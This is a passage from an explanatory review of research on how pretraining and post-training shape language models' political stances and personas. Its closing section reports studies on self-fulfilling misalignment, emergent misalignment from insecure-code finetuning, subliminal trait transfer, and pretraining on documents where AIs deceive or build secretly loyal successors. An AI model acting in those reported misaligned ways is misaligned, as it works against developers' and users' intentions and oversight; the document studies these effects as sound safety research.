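Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues ran this test on three model families in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). They took policy questions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. They used principal component analysis to combine each respondent's answers into one score, with Democrats on the negative side. In 2022, people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

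Each version of each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers scored its most common answer to each question.

| Model | Base version's score, 2022 questions | Shift left after post-training, 2022 | Shift left, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 0.65 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | about 0.15 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.73 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

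The first two base scores are approximate because they are inferred from the size of the shifts. The three assistants all scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions. On the 2024 questions they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, and strong Democrats averaged −2.53. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the lean or greatly amplified it. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, whereas the assistants were about as consistent as strong partisans.

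The study's standard prompt tells the model to pretend to be an American voter. If the base models received it too, a score near the centre may only mean that they predicted American voters' answers fairly well, not that they lean centrist by default. Dropping the instruction changed the finished assistants' answers only moderately (agreement between the two sets of answers was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but a base model relies much more on what its prompt suggests about the speaker.

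Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found much the same pattern in older versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral. They gave the models 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire, presenting each statement in 30 different ways. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the base models all scored around zero overall, and the assistants in every family scored further left.

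The main evidence on the other side comes from Ceron and colleagues, who found that the OLMo 3 base model already took the same sides as its corpus and the finished assistant, though more weakly. How much weight these results deserve depends on what can be learned about a base model from a score near zero, which may be very little.

### Base models that don't answer the question

A base model may follow a political question with another question or a website's menu instead of answering it. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo to respond with "yes" or "no". Usually neither word was among the ten most likely next tokens.

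Even when a base model chooses an option, the choice may have nothing to do with politics. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always answered "Support" when that option came first and "Oppose" when the order was reversed. The prompt's wording can also affect the answers. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, the base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond".

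Their scoring formula shows how easily such behaviour ends up at zero. For the left-wing statements, let B_left be the share the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and define B_right in the same way. The overall score is

(B_right − B_left) / 2

A model that agrees with everything has B_left = B_right = 1 and scores zero, as does a model that answers at random, because both of its values are near zero. This is right if the aim is to avoid finding a lean where there is none, but we can't tell from a zero whether a model is moderate or isn't responding to the content at all.

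Assistants, by contrast, understand the question but often decline to choose an answer. For several years, most researchers forced them to choose. Röttger and colleagues' 2024 study of the Political Compass Test found that ten of the twelve earlier papers using it on language models had made the models pick one of the four options. The study also tested ten assistants without that instruction. Five gave at most one valid answer to the 62 statements, and the highest share of valid answers from any assistant was about three-quarters. Annotators read a sample of the invalid answers and found that 63% contained arguments for both sides.

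Some prompts meant to force a choice added that the user would otherwise lose their job, which made some models comply and others stop answering. Small changes in wording also shifted scores. Asking how Mistral 7B "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Such differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

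Forced-choice questions distort comparisons between base models and assistants because they rule out the balanced answer that many assistants would otherwise give, while a base model may not have given a balanced answer anyway.

### Two models that both average zero

Suppose a test has ten questions, and each answer counts as −1 if it is left-wing and +1 if it is right-wing. One model answers every question at random. Another always gives the left-wing answer to five questions and the right-wing answer to the other five. Both average zero, although the second takes a firm side on every question.

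The variance of the answers across questions doesn't distinguish the split model from the random model either. Aldahoul and colleagues use this variance to measure how ideologically inconsistent a voter or model is. On a 46-question survey like theirs, it would be 1 for the split model and about 0.98 for the random model.

The two models differ in whether they repeat themselves. If each question is asked many times, the variance of all the answers divides into two parts:

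total variance = average variance within a question + variance of the questions' averages

| | Random model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | 0 | 0 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |
| Average variance within a question | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the questions' averages | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that two answers to the same question agree | 50% | 100% |

These values hold for a very large number of runs. With only ten runs per question, chance alone would give the random model's question averages a variance of about 0.1. The runs also have to sample words according to the model's probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely word, a model that gives "support" a probability of 51% will repeat it every time and appear to have a firm stance.

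Repeating a question doesn't catch every kind of empty answer. A model that always picks the first option gives consistent answers until the options are reordered. A model that agrees with every statement stays consistent even then, and on a test with five left-wing and five right-wing statements it gets the same score as the split model. To detect it, a test must also include the opposite of each statement, as Faulborn and colleagues' did.

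The three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave the same most common answer in both option orderings more than 85% of the time, whereas a model answering at random would do so about half the time. Their central scores therefore probably reflect a mix of fairly firm liberal and conservative answers. But a habit of supporting whatever policy the question names would also produce such a mix, and swapping the options wouldn't reveal that habit.

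In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of division to separate a model's randomness on a fixed prompt from the effects of changing the prompt's wording, language or format. They warn that near-zero scores in the smallest of their eight models may reflect a weak signal rather than centrism. By their calculation, answering the Political Compass Test at random gives an economic score with a variance of 3.91, or a typical distance from the centre of about two points. One run of a nearly random model therefore couldn't reveal a shift as small as the 0.61-point average that Feng and colleagues found after training RoBERTa on partisan news.

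### Completing someone else's questionnaire

Haller and colleagues got usable answers from base models by prompting them with 60 political questions and one Swiss politician's answers, followed by one more question. The model then predicted whether that politician said yes or no. They repeated this for up to 192 members of the national parliament. They defined a model's bias on a question as the average probability it gave to "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes.

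Post-training reversed the bias on some statements. For the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points, and the post-trained version underestimated it by 26.5. But the average size of the bias across all seven statements tested hardly changed (9.2 points before post-training and 9.4 after). None of the Llama or OLMo models was systematically too liberal or too conservative, although GPT-3.5 was mostly too liberal.

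The method didn't work for every model. OLMo's base version predicted "no" for every politician and every statement. The method also doesn't measure a model's default lean, since a model that predicted every politician perfectly would count as unbiased even if its writing leaned to one side when it wasn't imitating anyone. A low bias score is good evidence that a model can represent both sides fairly, but the model could still lean strongly when it writes as an assistant.

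### Partisan voices in one base model

Open completion is a more natural test for a base model because pretraining taught it to continue text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used it to compare the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and also examined what changed inside the network.

At each of its 32 layers, the network represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. In earlier work, Tam had run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant version and fitted a simple classifier to predict the author's party from the hidden state. At layer 18, the classifier's score ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. The classifier's weights define a direction ω, and the partisan score of any other text is the product of its hidden state h with that direction:

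s = h · ω

Positive scores are on the Republican side. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most about politics, history or science and a few about everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Assistant | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

Post-training cut the range by more than three-quarters. It also changed the text's point of view. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base version wrote as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and listed principles such as free enterprise and limited government. After "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as the American Civil Liberties Union, using "we". The post-trained assistant described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

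Those prompts strongly imply a speaker, since such a sentence is most likely to appear on the organisation's own website. Other prompts did not imply one. In response to these, the base version wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people" and that Donald Trump's presidency was "a disaster for the environment". It took sides by default, but not always the same side, much like the split model in the example above. However, Tam quotes only one completion for each of these prompts, and another run might well have praised Medicare for All. The assistant gave a balanced or descriptive answer every time.

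### What post-training left inside the model

To investigate the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each hidden state using a few entries from a dictionary of 32,768 "features". Tam read the 30 tweets that activated each feature most strongly and identified five features that seemed to represent political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. Some of the 84 sentences activated these features in the base version, but none did in the assistant. The labels are rough, though, since the feature for abortion and guns was also activated by sentences about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

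The analysis also explains why the assistant's scores were nearly all on the Republican side even though its text was balanced. About two-thirds of the average score was a constant inherited from the congressional tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets. A direction that separates two parties' tweets evidently reflects their style as well as their politics.

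To test whether the features affect what the model writes, Tam then added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state as the model generated text. Without this steering, the base version wrote that diversity programmes in the federal government are "not only a good idea, they are the law". When Tam added the anti-Biden feature, it described them as "a joke". The assistant version's description stayed neutral under the same steering, with at most a slight change of framing.

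Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place and severed its connection to the output. "Severed" seems too strong, because in earlier experiments Tam made the same assistant reverse its stances by pushing along the whole partisan direction. A much weaker connection would explain both results.

The study also covers only one small model, and other companies' post-training may work differently. The direction ω comes from the assistant, so, as Tam acknowledges, the base version's scores along it may not measure partisanship. The Heritage Foundation sentence scored about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, which suggests that the classifier was far outside the range it had learned from. Fitting a second classifier to the base version would show how much of the compression is real. The completions, which don't depend on the classifier, are the study's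 best evidence that post-training muted partisan voices the model had already learned.

### Watching stances change during post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training doesn't show which step changed it, so Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the process. They asked each version 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

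The example answers used in the first stage had a large and rapid effect. In one set, taken from the WildChat conversations with ChatGPT, 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on it made the smallest Llama model's answers on immigration more neutral by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training on it barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The model's default stance therefore depended on which examples it was trained on. However, Alpaca's answers were supportive on topics in general, so the increased support may reflect agreeableness more than a political lean.

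Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect than training on example answers. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances. When they wrote new pairs with opposite stances, one common method raised support for immigration by 53 points. The same method moved the model only part of the way when the preferred answers went against what it had learned from the example answers. In Parikh's study of brands, by contrast, preference training mattered more than example answers.

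Post-training can also amplify a small imbalance in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. On the questions they had trained on, the models became more one-sided than their data. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers might side with Democrats 85% of the time. On new questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far. The political text in OLMo 3's example answers leans even further left than the text in its corpus, so this amplification could turn a weak lean into a strong one without anyone intending it.

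Whether later training removes an existing lean depends on the method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, further training on balanced example answers removed the leans, but balanced preference training barely changed them. These leans came from earlier training on example answers, though, and a lean from pretraining might behave differently.

None of these experiments traces a stance back into pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave that to future work.

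### Selecting, amplifying, muting or creating a lean

Post-training can do several things to the attitudes in a base model, and the studies seem to have caught it doing different ones.

Post-training can mute political leanings, as in Tam's completions. *Whose Side Are You On?* found a milder effect when it compared base models with assistants on politicians' posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. Muting can also be accidental. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model to be helpful weakened a concern for animals that researchers had instilled late in pretraining, but training it to write code did not.

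Post-training can also select among attitudes learned in pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already have separate internal directions for several kinds of moral concern, and that post-training rearranges these directions rather than creating them. If political attitudes work similarly, a base model that writes as the ACLU in one document and as the Heritage Foundation in another has no single lean, and post-training could give it one by making it express some of these viewpoints more often than others.

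Post-training seems to have amplified an existing lean in Llama 3.1 70B, whose base version was already on the Democratic side in 2022. In Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, post-training seems to have created the lean, at least on that survey. But it could have done so without teaching the models any new attitudes. Their base versions already gave plenty of liberal answers, and giving those answers more often would produce the same shift in the score.

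The same model can show both muting and a shift to the left. Llama 3.1's assistants wrote balanced text in Tam's test but answered like strong Democrats in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey, although the two studies used different sizes of the model. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier research may be an artefact of forced choices. Forced choices can't fully explain it, because GPT-4o-mini took a consistent side on 111 issues in Röttger and colleagues' writing tasks, where it was free to stay neutral. Still, a survey that allows only "support" or "oppose" will overstate how often users encounter the lean.

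The disagreement over base models is harder to settle. Ceron and colleagues used statements from European voting guides, with zero meaning that a model takes each side equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues placed models relative to American voters, so their zero depends on American opinion. A model could lean slightly left on the European statements and still resemble an average American. But the American study's base models gave a nearly even mix of answers, which suggests that the different zero points don't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also tested different models, trained on different corpora.

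Recent base models also don't always reflect only what people wrote on the web. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. A lean in such a base model could have come from another model's post-training. Conversely, WildChat's neutral answers came from ChatGPT, whose habits may partly come from its own pretraining data.

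Combining different pretrained models with different post-training data would help separate the effects of the two stages. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Models built on the same pretrained network had more similar biases than models finetuned on the same instructions. For politics, a researcher could pretrain one model on a left-leaning corpus and another on a right-leaning one, then finetune one copy of each on mostly neutral example answers and another copy on mostly partisan ones. If the models' default stances followed the example answers regardless of the corpus, the opinion writing in pretraining would matter mainly as a source of viewpoints the models could express. If models pretrained on different corpora still had different defaults after identical post-training, some of the stance in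 the pretraining text would have survived.

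## Does a model take on an author's stance or learn many authors' voices?

Post-training can change which side a model takes without teaching it anything new about politics. This is easier to understand if the base model never had a stance of its own. On the persona account, a base model infers what kind of author is writing and continues the text as that author would. A model trained on a thousand editorials against rent control would therefore learn how opponents of rent control write without adopting their stance.

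### The case for many voices

Web text comes from people who contradict each other. Andreas argues that beliefs therefore belong only to the individual authors a model is imitating at the time, and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold any. He imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe.

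A base model two paragraphs into an editorial has ruled out many authors but could still continue as any of several others, because it didn't choose one at the start. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates a similar behavior with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot only makes each answer consistent with the previous ones, so if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A chatbot that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object first.

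Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no "true authentic voice". If a user gets it to produce a bigoted rant, this shows that the model can play a bigot, not that it really is one.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to assistants. Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the formal version of their model, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, and each post-training example is evidence about which persona the assistant is. Post-training shifts weight toward the personas that would probably have given the example answer.

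If a model learns many authors' voices, its stance should change with cues about the genre and speaker, even when the subject stays the same. It should also link the facts and attitudes typical of one kind of author, so training it on some of that author's views should lead it to express others that the training text never mentions. If models instead learned stances separately for each subject, training on opinions about rent control would not change the stance they express on gun control.

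### Do stances follow the speaker?

Some evidence for the first prediction appeared earlier, when the base version of Llama 3.1 wrote as the Heritage Foundation in one completion and as the ACLU in another. Andreas describes a similar result on a truthfulness test made up of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt included information about the test questions, so the difference came from the implied speaker.

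Models are worse at imitating particular social groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak compared early models' answers with polling data for 60 American demographic groups. The answers matched the groups' opinions poorly, even when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group.

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026) reports evidence that the models had learned what these groups think but failed to express it. The researchers estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal states instead of their answers. These estimates matched the real distribution of human answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. The information appeared in the middle layers, and much of it was lost in the final step that turns the internal state into words. The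 researchers also found internal features for different groups, and changing these moved the outputs closer to a group's opinions or further from them.

Part of the improvement may come from the measurement, because researchers usually have to fit such a probe to real answers before using it. Still, the improvement suggests that models have learned more voices than a prompt can reliably bring out. For example, a model that imitates retired farmers badly may still have learned their views quite well.

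### Do facts and attitudes travel together?

An early test of the second prediction used truthfulness as the trait. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, finetuned Alpaca, an early assistant, on true answers to some of the misleading questions that Andreas describes, then tested it on the rest. The questions had no facts in common. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate.

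| Finetuning | Truthful answers to unseen questions | Truthful answers on a second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 7% | 31% |
| General trivia questions | 15% | 45% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, that models therefore learn to treat them as one kind of author, and that training on true answers selects this persona. But they acknowledge that many of the questions contain a false assumption, which makes "no" a good guess. On the second test, a separate set of common misconceptions, the gain from training on true answers was well within the margin of error. The harm from training on false answers was large on both tests, so the evidence is better for an untruthful persona than for a truthful one.

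They also trained a small network on made-up arithmetic to examine when such personas form. Each line of the training data named its author and gave a calculation with an invented operator, which had one right meaning and one wrong one. In one corpus, two authors were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong about all of them. In another, each of the three was right about only two operators. Both corpora also included other authors, whose calculations in the training data used only three of the operators.

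In the first corpus, the network predicted that a new author who was right about three operators would be right about the fourth. In the second, it predicted that the most accurate new author would be wrong, apparently because the most similar familiar author was wrong about that operator. The network therefore generalized a trait reliably to new subjects only when authors in the corpus came in clusters.

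This suggests that political attitudes should spread more easily than most others. Americans' views on gun control and abortion tend to be correlated, but their views on rent control and kettles probably aren't.

Joshi and colleagues could also recover both the right and the wrong answer from the network's internal state before it generated either. They suggest that finetuning may only need to change which answer a model gives. Post-training may similarly change which political stance a model expresses.

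### A century inferred from bird names

Marks and colleagues describe a test in which Betley and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38.

Bayes' rule shows how so narrow a habit could have such a broad effect. For any two personas,

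odds after an example = odds before × P(example | persona 1) / P(example | persona 2)

Suppose the odds that the assistant is a nineteenth-century writer rather than a modern one start at one to a million, and that a nineteenth-century writer is ten times as likely to use each archaic name. After six names the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favor of the nineteenth-century writer. The model then draws on everything else it has learned about such writers, which would include their attitudes.

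The calculation treats each name as independent evidence, so it overstates the evidence. A modern birdwatcher who likes old names would use all of them, and the training examples can't rule out that persona. Which persona the model adopts depends on how common each was in the corpus. The number of states is also a fact, so asking the same model about women's suffrage or empire would test more directly whether it absorbed attitudes.

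Training models on insecure code has produced the best evidence against the simpler explanation that they only learn which words and ideas tend to occur together, without representing authors at all. Models trained to write code with hidden security flaws can start expressing a wish to harm people. But according to Marks and colleagues, this doesn't happen if the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. The code is the same, but the request implies that the programmer is following instructions rather than acting maliciously.

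The second prediction has also failed at least once. Terry's two models with opposite preferences in sports teams should have diverged politically, but their answers were usually similar. Perhaps a favourite team is too weak a clue to someone's politics. But that explanation could excuse almost any failure of the account unless researchers first measure how strongly team preference and politics correlate in the corpus.

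### Models that have read only old texts

Developers have also excluded modern authors by training models from scratch on text from before a certain date. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on up to 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur warns that the models reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. Such statements show that the prejudice is a default only if they also appear in response to neutral prompts.

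Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked for moral judgements more directly. They used talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Talkie completed each sentence several times with a verdict and a reason, and the researchers favoured the most frequent verdict.

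In the experiment, 240 people tried to predict the verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. Talkie's verdicts were apparently less moral than people had expected from the 1920s. But the ratings measure talkie's attitudes only indirectly, and the two models also differ in style and ability.

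Yakura and colleagues caution that talkie doesn't show what people at the time believed. *Chronologic* (2026) raises a similar doubt, since the written record is a biased sample of the past and a model trained on it may still struggle to write as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s. These problems are serious for historians but matter less here, because a model can absorb attitudes from texts even if those texts represent their period badly.

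Modern influences are a bigger problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that talkie correctly identifies the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text. They also argue that ordinary post-training brings modern perspectives back into historical models, because today's people or models write the example answers. For their own model, whose corpus ends in 1913, they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical source, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Old-fashioned verdicts from talkie are therefore fairly good evidence that attitudes in the corpus survived post-training, but modern-sounding ones could have come from either later text in the corpus or post-training.

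Researchers have measured a similar effect over shorter periods by finetuning each model on novels from a single decade. Portrayals of women in leadership roles rose from 8% with 1950s novels to 22% with 2010s novels. This change may reflect what the models learned about who held power in each decade as much as any attitude towards women.

### Can style carry a stance?

Perhaps a writing style can imply a set of political opinions, just as a few bird names can imply a century. Researchers looked for this effect in a small experiment using conversations with no political content. They took four copies of a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and gave each preference training on about 600 pairs of chatbot answers. Each copy was trained on the preferences of people from a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico).

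The training slightly affected the copies' style. On neutral prompts, the American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. The researchers found no reliable difference in the other 19 features they compared. On international survey questions, none of the four copies matched its own country's opinions reliably better than the other countries'.

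This result is weak evidence that style doesn't carry stance. The model was tiny, and a classifier could tell the American copy's text from the British copy's only 53% of the time, so there was hardly any national style that could carry opinions. Chatbots also wrote all of the answers, and the raters contributed only their preferences, which reveal much less about someone's background than their own writing does.

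Cloud and colleagues (2025) got a very different result, which they call subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then finetuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and beginning replies with "Purrfect!"

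The persona account doesn't explain this well, because a reader couldn't tell from a list like "845, 778, 982" that its author loves cats. A more likely explanation is that the teacher and student started out as the same model. The numbers may carry traces specific to that model, which training then reproduces in the student. The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

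Subliminal learning offers little evidence about whether human style carries stance, because a newspaper columnist doesn't share a network with the model trained on the column. It is more relevant when developers train a model on text written by related models. In that case, filtering the text for opinions might not keep a stance out.

### Who chooses the default voice?

The main objection to the persona account is that some voice has to be the default. A base model may have no voice of its own, but when a prompt names no speaker, its answers depend on the mix of authors in its corpus. A user would struggle to distinguish a model that imitates opponents of rent control seven times out of ten from one that has absorbed a stance.

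Defenders of the account can reply that developers choose the model's voice in post-training. Few people use base models, and developers train assistants on many examples of one helpful, polite character. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that models represent this character as similar to helpful, professional humans, along an internal dimension that exists before post-training. If developers pick a voice of that kind, adding more angry columns to the corpus should make little difference.

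But post-training examples can't cover every subject. If none of them mentions rent control, then on the persona account the assistant's stance on it comes from what helpful professionals in the corpus tend to say. Suppose 60% of all the authors who discuss rent control are in favour, but only 30% of those who write like helpful professionals are. Post-training on nothing but recipes and spreadsheets could then produce an assistant that leans against rent control.

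So the mix of authors still matters, but the reply changes which part of it matters. A textbook or a calm newspaper analysis would influence an assistant's default more than a ranting blog would, even if the corpus contained far more rants.

Besides choosing a voice, post-training can give a model preferences that affect what it writes as somebody else. Outside the chat format, assistants mostly still write like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. But in another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that Claude would solve a dice problem, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. Claude made the coin land heads 88% of the time and tails 1%, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes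 about equal chances in tests of this kind. If political stances have the same effect, post-training could change how a model voices every side.

An experiment with an invented policy could separate the effect of the overall mix of opinions in the training data from the effect of the voice the model adopts. Researchers would write two corpora, each with equal numbers of polite and blunt authors. In the first, 90% of the polite authors and 10% of the blunt ones would support the policy. In the second, the figures would be reversed, so overall support would be 50% in both. Researchers would pretrain one model on each corpus and post-train both on the same polite answers about other subjects. If only the overall mix matters, both assistants should support the policy about half the time. If the assistant inherits the opinions of authors who sound like it, support should be near 90% in the first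 model and 10% in the second. Adding a few answers that oppose the policy to the post-training data would then show how easily post-training can override inherited opinions.

Researchers could use historical models to test whether post-training can supply attitudes that the pretraining corpus lacks. They could take a base model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier, post-train it on modern answers about cooking and arithmetic, and then ask it whether married women should have paid jobs. If post-training only selects among voices learned in pretraining, the most modern view the model could produce is that of a progressive from 1913. If it answered like someone from the 2020s, post-training must have supplied an attitude that none of its pretraining authors held.

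## Does writing about AI change how AI assistants behave?

Unlike a corpus that ends in 1913, a current one contains a great deal of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers, columns on whether to trust chatbots, and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. This writing is a special case because it describes the kind of thing that the model will later become. The model might learn from it how its own character behaves, which it wouldn't learn from an editorial on rent control.

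### How a description could come true

If AIs in stories usually resist being switched off, a model trained on those stories learns to predict resistance when a text puts an AI in that position. Later, post-training and the instructions at the start of a chat identify the model as an AI assistant. If the model predicts the assistant's behaviour partly from what it learned about AIs in general, the assistant may resist too, even though nobody trained it to.

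Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

A model trained on writing about AI might learn the author's attitude as well as the behavior the author describes. Most safety researchers who write about deceptive AI do so because they oppose it. A model that absorbed their attitude would deceive less, but one that learned only that AIs deceive people might deceive more.

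### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents, a stage called midtraining. The four main versions differed in their text about AI:

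- an unfiltered version, trained on the ordinary corpus
- a filtered version, trained after a list of keywords had removed most documents about AI
- a negative version, trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action
- a positive version, trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose the aligned action

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers and film summaries. The keyword filter removed any document that mentioned "Skynet" or "OpenAI", but it removed documents that mentioned a robot only if they also contained a word like "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced with repeated documents from the rest.

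To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety texts. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations, averaging nearly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. In the prompts, the researchers told each base model that it was an AI and presented the options in both orders.

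The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action:

| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Negative | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Positive | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect on the base models, and this effect extended to the textbook questions. The negative documents had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions.

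The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. A model that guessed on 70% of the questions and chose the misaligned action on 30% of the rest would score 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%. A model with the same preferences that never guessed would score 30%. So filtering could have made the model guess less often without changing its preferences. But such a large difference in guessing seems unlikely, because the two versions scored the same on a general-knowledge test after post-training.

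The similarity between the documents and the questions might explain the score of 9%, which guessing can't. Even the textbook questions pose the same sort of dilemma. Fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well when Tice and colleagues tried it instead. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is about plot and scenery. The synthetic documents also barely changed the models' scores on a test of broad personality traits such as extraversion. The models may have learned how AIs act in a particular kind of dilemma without acquiring a generally better character.

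### What survived post-training

All four versions then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The positive version remained the least misaligned, although its rate rose from 9% to 13%. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests, but their questions are about topics like deception and power-seeking.

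The negative version ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what would be expected if descriptions of AI were self-fulfilling. One explanation the researchers offer is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The result changed when the researchers added synthetic documents only at the very end of base-model training, using less than a tenth as many tokens. The base model's misalignment rate fell to 1% with positive documents and rose to 74% with negative ones. After post-training, the rates were 15% and 46%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered version. The 74% rate is the study's best evidence that descriptions of bad AIs can produce bad behaviour, because it is far above the level of guessing. But it came from concentrated exposure at the end of training, as did the effect of Chinese scripted news on Llama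 2, so science fiction scattered through an ordinary corpus may have much less effect.

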